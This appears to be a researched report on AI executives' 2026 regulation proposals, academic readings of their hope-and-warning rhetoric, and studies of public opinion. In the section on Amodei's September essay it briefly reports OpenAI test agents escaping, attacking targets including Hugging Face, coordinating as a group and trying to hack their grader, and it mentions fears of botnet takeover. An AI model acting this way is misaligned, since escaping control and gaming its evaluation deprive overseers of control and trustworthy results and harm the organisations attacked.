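By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had published plans for regulating frontier AI within about five weeks of one another. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them and restrict access to models that are too dangerous. All three thought the United States should lead, and they emphasised near-term threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

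This was a considerable change for Altman from his Senate testimony 14 months earlier. However, the plans from all three would apply only to a small class of models that their companies are among the few able to build, and none of them wanted strict rules for the whole industry.

The executives disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. That power matters because a company can ignore a certificate that no law requires, or look for a more lenient certifier.

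### The call to slow down on 12 September

In September, Amodei (2026) moved from calling for tests of models to calling for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He began the essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

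Amodei said he changed his mind because AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI increasingly helping to build its successors. He also feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason was the escape of OpenAI's test agents, whose targets included the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked as a group, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

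Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so they could check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government help.
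- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. He still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. In an interview, he called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). He also argued that "we owe it to humanity to try" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*).

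Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Hassabis backed the general direction, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Of the three, only Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Their support did not commit them to Amodei's specific steps, but it was unusual for the heads of competing laboratories to agree publicly that they were moving too fast.

Three days later, Altman went a little further and said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). On 23 September, he told the United Nations Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Six days later, the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

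### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. He again started with medicine, which he said had first drawn him to AI. He argued that AI's risks depend on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and are not a fixed probability like a roll of dice. He thought the right choices could make the risks "very small".

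Amodei bases his case for continuing to build AI on this belief. He wrote that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build the technology first, the benefits are great and safe AI is possible. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argued that a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

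The essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it, when they begin to use it internally and when they sell it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. In June, Amodei had asked only that the government be able to block releases.

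Amodei's most novel proposal was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could continue research with older models during the wait, so the rule would slow progress without stopping it. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day version itself and might extend it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

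In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much difference this would make. In the group's model, if the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right, the proposal would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei had hoped for in September, unless the agency lengthened the wait or his other measures added a lot of delay.

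The fifth element would tie progress to safety. In September, Amodei had considered having the government either limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities or block models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. By November he preferred the thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, pointed out that this would be close to a licence to train, and that it was the most far-reaching idea in the essay but got the least attention. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He thinks officials would inevitably face contested judgments about which models are too risky, though he agrees they should have the power to block them.

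Amodei also wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He wrote that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, but complained that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

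Critics soon asked whether Anthropic would support such a law, because a leaked federal bill it had drafted contained broad limits on state rules. Amodei answered on 7 December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He acknowledged that the limits were too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He promised that the company would back all five elements and said he would be closely involved in state and federal lawmaking in the coming months.

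### OpenAI's limits and Hassabis's support for a global pact

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Its first paragraph combines promise and warning. They wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They said AI was already bringing benefits in the form of scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and defence against cyberattacks. But they warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

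Amodei was mainly concerned that companies would not have enough time to make their systems safe, whereas Altman and Brockman thought a system could be too intelligent even if its developers had made it safe. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits and raise them as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. They argued that the rules must be shared because otherwise cautious laboratories would fall behind.

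They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word (or piece of a word) a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about 10, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is convenient because researchers can calculate it from text alone, but it is not obviously a good measure of danger. The score depends on the text researchers choose, and it doesn't directly measure how well a model can deceive people or attack a computer network. It is also a poor way to compare AI with people, who rarely need to predict text one word at a time.

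*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the memo doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Parekh pointed out that it also doesn't give governments a role in enforcement. The memo is less specific than Altman's 2015 proposal for a regulator. Altman wrote more forcefully on X the same day that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get", according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

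Hassabis endorsed a statement that day by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, rather than publishing a new plan. Burnham wanted countries to unite around the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his appeal in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) after he spoke to a parliamentary committee. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human instruction. He wanted developers to disclose the risks they find and let independent experts test the most powerful models, 凤凰网 reported in *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026). He also planned to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

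Hassabis responded that human oversight and evolving safety standards were essential to managing AI's risks and realising its potential, and that he looked forward to working with governments to find the right balance. This amounted to support for an international agreement, but not for a particular waiting period, threshold or penalty.

VandeHei and Allen reported that Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Ten years earlier, the Partnership on AI, which he helped launch, had not asked for any regulation.

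### Executives who disagree

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, is the most prominent dissenter. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Huang argued that developers make a technology safe by working in the open, where others can check their work, and objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few companies should build it. In early 2026 he added that stories about the end of the world had done real damage, partly because they discourage the investment that would make AI safer.

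Huang and Amodei also disagree about China. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that democracies can be careful without losing their lead. Huang argues that export controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and that the United States benefits when the rest of the world builds AI on American hardware. Parekh wrote in December that the two had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

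Huang's company would lose sales under export controls, just as Amodei's might gain from rules that restrict freely available models. A cap on computing power would also threaten Nvidia more than the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers would, since a cap would directly reduce demand for chips, as Parekh observed. These interests don't make Huang's arguments wrong. Outsiders can find flaws more easily in an open model, although its developer can't withdraw it if they find something dangerous.

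Zuckerberg moved away from his dismissal of "doomsday scenarios" but did not adopt Amodei's position. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version of it. He acknowledged "novel safety concerns" and said that Meta would need to be careful about which models it made freely available, but he left those decisions to the company.

### How the requests changed

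The table shows the main requests in order. Between 2023 and early 2026 they became weaker, then stronger. Even on 30 November 2026, Amodei and Altman differed on whether a government should enforce the limits.

| Date | Statement | Main request | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei, Senate testimony | Safety tests before release | Government |
| September 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | More chips and energy | Nobody |
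| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Public discussion of limits | Nobody |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Disclosure of safety practices | Government |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Compulsory outside tests, power to block releases | Government |
| July 2026 | Plans by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei | Outside tests before release | One US-led body, with its legal powers in dispute |
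| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Evaluators inside companies, coordinated slowdown | Companies, with government support |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Wait of 60 to 90 days, power to block training | Government |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, OpenAI memo | Shared limits on superintelligence | Not stated |

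## How do the promise and the warning work together?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei and Altman both paired hopes for AI with warnings about it, as they had done for years. The simplest explanation is that the hopes and warnings follow from the same belief that AI will become extremely capable. Scholars who have closely read executives' texts think the pairing also supports the claim that the companies now building AI are the right ones to build it and to advise on its rules.

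### One belief behind both claims

A technology's benefits and dangers often have the same source. An AI system that understands biology well enough to design medicines may also be able to design a pathogen. Amodei reasoned this way in January 2026, when he wrote that if progress continued, AI would be better than people "at essentially everything" within a few years. According to Axios, he expected such machines to produce biological agents or weapons systems as well as words and videos.

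AI companies have stated this belief openly from the start. OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that the benefits of human-level AI were "hard to fathom" and the possible damage "equally hard to imagine", in an announcement quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, a 2023 position statement, said that AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, but that Anthropic wasn't confident the change would go well. It acknowledged that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so".

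If executives really believe in both the promise and the danger of AI, that belief is enough to explain why they mention both, without a communications strategy. Altman was already predicting great companies and the end of the world together in June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed.

But the idea that AI will be very capable doesn't explain everything in these texts. It doesn't imply that AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, or that any particular company should build it. It also doesn't explain why the emphasis changes, as Altman's did between 2015 and 2024 even though he still expected superintelligence.

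### Shared pictures of the future

Several scholars study these questions using the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a desirable future that people expect technology to bring. This picture guides investment and policy. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept in 2009 in a study of nuclear energy. They defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". By this definition, many people must share the picture, institutions must build it into their plans and budgets, and prominent people must keep presenting it in public.

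Jasanoff and Kim wrote about governments. Later researchers found that companies, journalists and campaigners also promote competing imaginaries, as Molina Avila (2025) notes in *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation on OpenAI's public language. An imaginary can also help bring about the future it describes. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites Bareis and Katzenbach, who studied AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and described a "lock-in" effect. Once governments have invested in a promised future, they need a return and have a promise to keep, so it becomes harder to change course.

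Warnings of catastrophe support an imaginary by making the desirable future it describes seem easy to lose, which gives careful guardians a role. Molina Avila found that after 2019, when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, the company increasingly described AI both as an answer to humanity's greatest problems and as an existential threat. Together, the two descriptions let OpenAI present itself as both an innovator and a responsible developer.

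### What close readings have found

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading in which a researcher examines how a writer's word choices, omissions and position give a text authority. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times longer and full of qualifications. Barkett nevertheless found that both men do the same four things:

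- They distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei objected to AI leaders who talk like a "prophet", but went on to suggest that AI could double the human lifespan. Altman only conceded, in a sentence, that the story would not be entirely positive.
- They present advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", and reduces decades of competing research programmes and investment decisions to three words, "deep learning worked".
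- They admit risks without making their predictions any more modest. Altman mentions fears about jobs, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- They make their companies seem necessary without advertising them. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice, and in both essays "we" can mean either humanity or the people building AI.

Barkett accepts that such essays may also serve the companies' existing interests by reassuring investors and reducing the risk of strict regulation. But he thinks a chief executive who writes as a guardian of humanity's future is helping to create that role and to claim it. He argues that two competitors with such different styles would not write so similarly unless something about their companies' position pushed them to, and he doesn't accuse either man of bad faith.

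That inference is weaker than it looks because the two men had influenced each other. Amodei commented on Altman's drafts in 2015 and later worked at OpenAI. Barkett allows that imitation may be part of the explanation, but he has no company in a different position to compare them with. His first finding is also hard to disprove, since he treats Amodei's rejection of prophecy as a way of claiming a prophet's authority. Barkett does propose testing whether a qualification narrows the claims that follow it, and he says Amodei's preface fails this test. Yet Amodei lists five things that would limit even a very intelligent system, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. Barkett calls this a real analytical effort but thinks its main function is to make the predictions look calculated.

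Pérez-Urbina came to a different view of the same two essays. His study covers 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven authors: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Suleyman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He labelled individual sentences that expressed or contradicted an excessive faith in technology, which he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", as well as sentences that responded to concerns about AI. He then calculated two scores from weighted counts per 1,000 words:

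- Adherence = pro-doctrine score − anti-doctrine score
- Balance = the smaller of the two scores ÷ their sum

A text with a pro-doctrine score of 10 and an anti-doctrine score of 5 would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third. A perfectly balanced text would have an adherence of 0 and a balance of one half.

*The Intelligence Age* was among the texts with the highest adherence. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign techno-optimism" because Amodei tempers his high hopes by arguing that progress is not automatic and by proposing remedies that are not mainly technical. Barkett had called the two essays' underlying structure identical. They disagree partly because Barkett looked at how each argument is arranged, whereas Pérez-Urbina counted what its sentences say.

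In 10 of the 14 texts, Pérez-Urbina found a nearly utopian future combined with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author admitted a risk but then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical solution. The exception, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, admits no risks. These findings are the best evidence that executives' long written warnings rarely appear on their own. However, the labels make the pattern easy to find, because a technical remedy counts as a sign of faith in technology even when it is sensible. An executive who admits that a model could be dangerous and proposes better software to contain it raises the text's adherence score.

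The choice of texts also limits both studies. Pérez-Urbina left out most speeches and interviews and anything under 750 words. This excluded Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing eligible, and the extinction statement, which contains a warning but no promise. He collected his texts in March 2025, and the two essays Barkett studied date from 2024, when executives were mostly stressing AI's benefits. Amodei's later essays would be a harder test for both studies, because a warning that leads to a request for government power to block a model's release is hard to describe as a concession that changes nothing.

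Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the promise and the warning might be more effective together. The paper is theoretical. It draws on statements by AGI's promoters and critics but does not analyze a fixed set of texts. It distinguishes nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, from what the term means and when AGI will arrive to how it would affect the economy and human survival. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but "deep hype" can last much longer because its promises are too large and distant for anyone to check yet. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that talk of salvation and talk of apocalypse both sustain attention and investment by making AGI seem urgent and unavoidable.

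Parts of this argument are now badly out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves treated AGI as almost entirely speculative, but by June 2026 Amodei could point out that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Some of the predictions can also now be checked, including Amodei's 2024 suggestion that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. The paper also gets its chronology wrong, placing the pause letter of March 2023 after Altman's Senate testimony that May. The argument still applies to warnings of extinction, which nobody can confirm in advance.

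Bareis looked for recurring metaphors and stories in the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He identified four elements of the excitement about ChatGPT: companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, the bots' uncanny behaviour alarmed users and journalists, the press portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle, and prominent people described AI as either an apocalypse or an almost religious calling.

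The press sometimes made the story more dramatic than executives did. Bareis found that the *New York Times* used the battle metaphor more than the chief executives, and Pichai told the newspaper that he sometimes worried when people used the word "race". The 17 figures also include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the scientists Hinton and Bengio, so the talk of apocalypse did not come only from people selling AI.

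Bareis also writes that this talk silenced questions about who owns AI models and data, but newspaper articles and blog posts can't establish that. Researchers would have to study audiences or lawmakers, as Hoes and Gilardi did when they tested whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's immediate harms. Barkett is more careful, describing the two essays as attempts to create an imaginary. An imaginary is by definition collectively held, and a close reading of Altman and Amodei can show how they claim authority but not whether anyone accepts the claim.

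### The case for building it anyway

Dual framing leads to an obvious question: why would anyone build something they consider so dangerous? In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach, a blogger who worked through a dozen of Amodei's interviews and many of his essays, traces Anthropic's answer to the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies help to build it. The full argument has four steps:

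1. Someone will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. It will be powerful enough to do immense good or immense harm.
3. Careless or hostile builders would be more dangerous than responsible ones.
4. Responsible companies should therefore lead the field and advise governments on the rules.

Executives argue most fully for the claim that AI is powerful. In June, Amodei cited as evidence that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most code, and that capabilities had risen predictably with computing power for more than a decade. Many experts used to be sceptical. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers published in March 2025 and cited by the AI Now Institute, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But the argument doesn't require AGI in the strict sense, because a model that can break into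 banks is already powerful enough to make its builder's character important.

Executives often assume that AI is inevitable. Anthropic has described its strategy as a "calculated bet" that applies "if powerful AI is coming regardless", in a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika. The AI Now Institute objects that treating the race as if it had its own momentum gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

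The weaker version of the claim is that AI would still arrive if one company withdrew, which is plausible because its competitors have the money and expertise to continue. This version is compatible with strict regulation. Musk used it in 2017 to argue for a regulator that could make every company pause, because any company that paused alone would fall behind its competitors. The stronger version is that AI would arrive even if governments tried to stop it. Supporting this version requires evidence about what governments can enforce, and it could become self-fulfilling if all governments believed it and never tried.

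Hardly anyone would dispute that a careless builder is worse than a careful one, but a company making this argument also assumes that it is careful itself and that its presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. Amodei has acknowledged that leading the field also speeds it up. Critics may also disagree about who counts as dangerous. Kouteiheika mocked Anthropic's claim to safety because of its work with the US Department of Defense, and thought the greater risk was that the rich and powerful would keep AI for themselves.

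The conclusion that companies should advise on the rules also depends on the assumption that technical knowledge qualifies someone to judge which risks matter most. Engineers know better than most people what a model can do, but they can't infer from that how much unemployment a society should accept in return for faster medical research. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, the company's executives have defined safety mainly in terms of catastrophe, which draws attention away from nearer problems such as job losses. This criticism applies less to Amodei, who devoted a section of his June essay to employment and wrote that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with AI on their own.

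Barkett's remedy is public forums where companies have to present their commercial interests as such, and where people discuss the main decisions about AI as choices that could go another way.

### The race with China

The argument so far could lead to a law that slows all companies equally, but adding competition with China can reverse that conclusion. If AI is as dangerous as executives say, it may seem even more important that a hostile government doesn't get it first, so the warning becomes a reason to hurry. The AI Now Institute argues that warnings about existential risk have contributed to the idea of an arms race in this way, and connects those warnings to increasingly aggressive American export controls.

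Amodei made the military argument in June, when he compared AI to nuclear weapons and suggested that a country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted democracies to form a coalition that would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and he hoped the whole world eventually would. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticised this picture of AI as a weapon of nation-states, though it noted that Anthropic was also calling for binding audits. Amodei therefore didn't treat the race as a reason to leave American companies unregulated.

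Amodei treated competition with authoritarian countries as a limit on how far democracies could slow AI development. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries would continue. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce an agreement. On this view, democracies can be only as careful as their lead allows, and chip controls are useful partly because they extend that lead. Quartz drew a bleaker lesson from the essay, that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it.

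The race argument is stronger when the main danger is that a government will use AI to conquer or oppress people, because then it clearly matters who builds it first. If the main danger is instead that nobody will be able to control the system, winning the race with an unsafe model doesn't protect the winner, and China's government has its own reasons to avoid building one. Amodei worries about both dangers, so his case for staying ahead is strongest when the systems are controllable.

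It is also uncertain whether China would ever agree to slow down. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether evidence that could persuade China might still emerge, for example from an audit of a badly misbehaving model. No country has negotiated a treaty on systems this capable, so there is little basis for confidence either way. By September, Amodei himself wanted democracies to try for an agreement.

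## Do the warnings make the public want regulation?

Most Americans wanted stricter rules for AI well before its leading developers called for a slowdown in September 2026. Experiments show that reading about extinction makes people think AI is more dangerous. But nobody has tested whether an executive's warning, alone or paired with a promise, raises support for regulation. The closest evidence comes from experiments with news headlines, tests of campaign messages, and polls taken before and after the executives spoke.

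### Headlines about extinction

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in *Scientific American* in 2023. Hoes and Gilardi call it the distraction hypothesis, and they ran their three experiments mainly to test it.

They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

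The headlines about extinction made people take the danger somewhat more seriously. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than people who read nothing. In the third experiment, the difference was 0.25 points on the five-point scale and 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, though the latter was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

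The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they slightly increased it, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. Only the second experiment gave the distraction hypothesis any real support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). They also rated present harms as 0.36 points more likely, but this change was well short of significance after correction. Neither change reappeared in the third and largest experiment, where the differences were 0.11 and 0.07 points.

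The distraction hypothesis looks weak as a claim about the public, because even people who had just read about extinction thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction warnings could still lead an editor or a senator to neglect present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about their support for AI governance and about a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on capability, likelihood and impact and does not discuss those answers. It is therefore strong evidence about how headlines affect fear, but not about whether that fear makes people want regulation.

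### Messages that move people to act

Messages about extinction did badly when researchers asked Americans which messages would get them to do something. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets.

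Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

Trippenbach, Scala and their co-authors work on public campaigns. Trippenbach and Scala belong to the Seismic Foundation, which studies which parts of the public will respond to messages about AI risk, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want a popular movement for AI regulation, and an earlier Seismic survey had already led them towards jobs and relationships as themes. But they also believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

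The test could only rank messages against one another because every group saw a message, so even the lowest-ranked theme could have raised support for regulation. Participants also had to predict what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, and people are often wrong about what influences them. The results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi because a headline about extinction can make AI seem more dangerous even if a message about jobs feels more urgent.

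Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and become defensive when they can't. This idea comes from terror management theory, a body of research on how people respond to thoughts of mortality.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover.

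The first explanation fits the results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind but did moderately well. Death also came up in focus groups on children and AI, where participants repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves. The third explanation fits better, because most people have a job or know a child, but it is flexible enough to fit many other results. For example, the 1983 television film *The Day After* changed how Americans felt about nuclear war, which few of them had experienced. The authors explain this by saying that the Second World War and the bombing of Hiroshima had made nuclear war easy to imagine. They acknowledge that nobody has tested any of the three explanations directly on messages about AI.

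A simpler possibility is that many people in 2025 didn't believe AI could cause extinction. If so, the message could become more persuasive as evidence of dangerous behaviour accumulates, and the October 2025 ranking may already be out of date.

### Longer warnings

An executive's essay gives readers far more than a headline does. The main experiment in Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and mostly found that it doesn't. A separate group of 97 Americans read long excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons and called for immediate action.

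After the reading, this group had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, though some of that drop may have come from the questions about testing, which were different before and after the reading. The drop matters because outside testing was the main thing Hassabis, Altman and Amodei asked for in July 2026. Readers who lose faith in tests might demand stricter rules, or they might conclude that rules won't work. Participants' fear of losing control of AI didn't clearly change, and nobody asked them about regulation.

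The Harvard event in March 2026 was more involved than any reading task. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments for much longer. He also co-wrote the resulting paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

The mean estimate of the risk rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose by 20 points, but that overstates the change because participants chose from seven ranges rather than giving exact numbers, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 participants, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described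 experts did.

The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of voters in a July 2023 national poll and only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who attend a lecture on human extinction are probably also more willing than most to be persuaded by it.

### From concern to support for rules

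People who think AI is dangerous tend to want more regulation. Bullock and colleagues found this in the United States, where people who trusted the government to regulate AI were also more supportive of restrictions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar link between perceived risk and support for regulation across Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference in that study, though it did in the American survey.

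*Governing Artificial Intelligence* also used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for government authority counts against self-governance, because an executive who persuades the public that AI is dangerous is persuading people who, on average, would rather have a government in charge than a company.

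These surveys can't show that fear causes support for regulation, but the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues can, at least for one kind of harm. The unfavourable text lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on a scale from -100 to 100, but raised support for regulating AI companies by only about 5. One reason may be that support was already fairly high, at about 42 points in the control group.

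### The speaker, the promise and the race with China

No experiment has combined the features that make AI executives' statements distinctive. None has measured whether support for regulation differs when people hear from an AI executive rather than an independent scientist or an official. None has tested a promise and a warning together against each alone, or added the argument that China will win if America slows down.

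The closest evidence on named executives comes from focus groups Engagious ran in the summer of 2026. In July, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's escaped model, which most participants had not heard before, and the new script was much more persuasive. This suggests that an actual incident persuades people more than an executive's warning. But the August groups contained different people, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the comparison is rough.

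Participants in the July groups supported all six policies in the script, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If that is typical, executives don't need to warn of catastrophe to win public support for regulation, because ordinary worries about jobs, children and privacy are enough.

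Researchers can randomly assign people to read real warnings. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts one of four passages, including an old warning by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. But each writer made a different argument, and Joy's was mostly about technologies other than AI. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message, and experts may react differently from the public.

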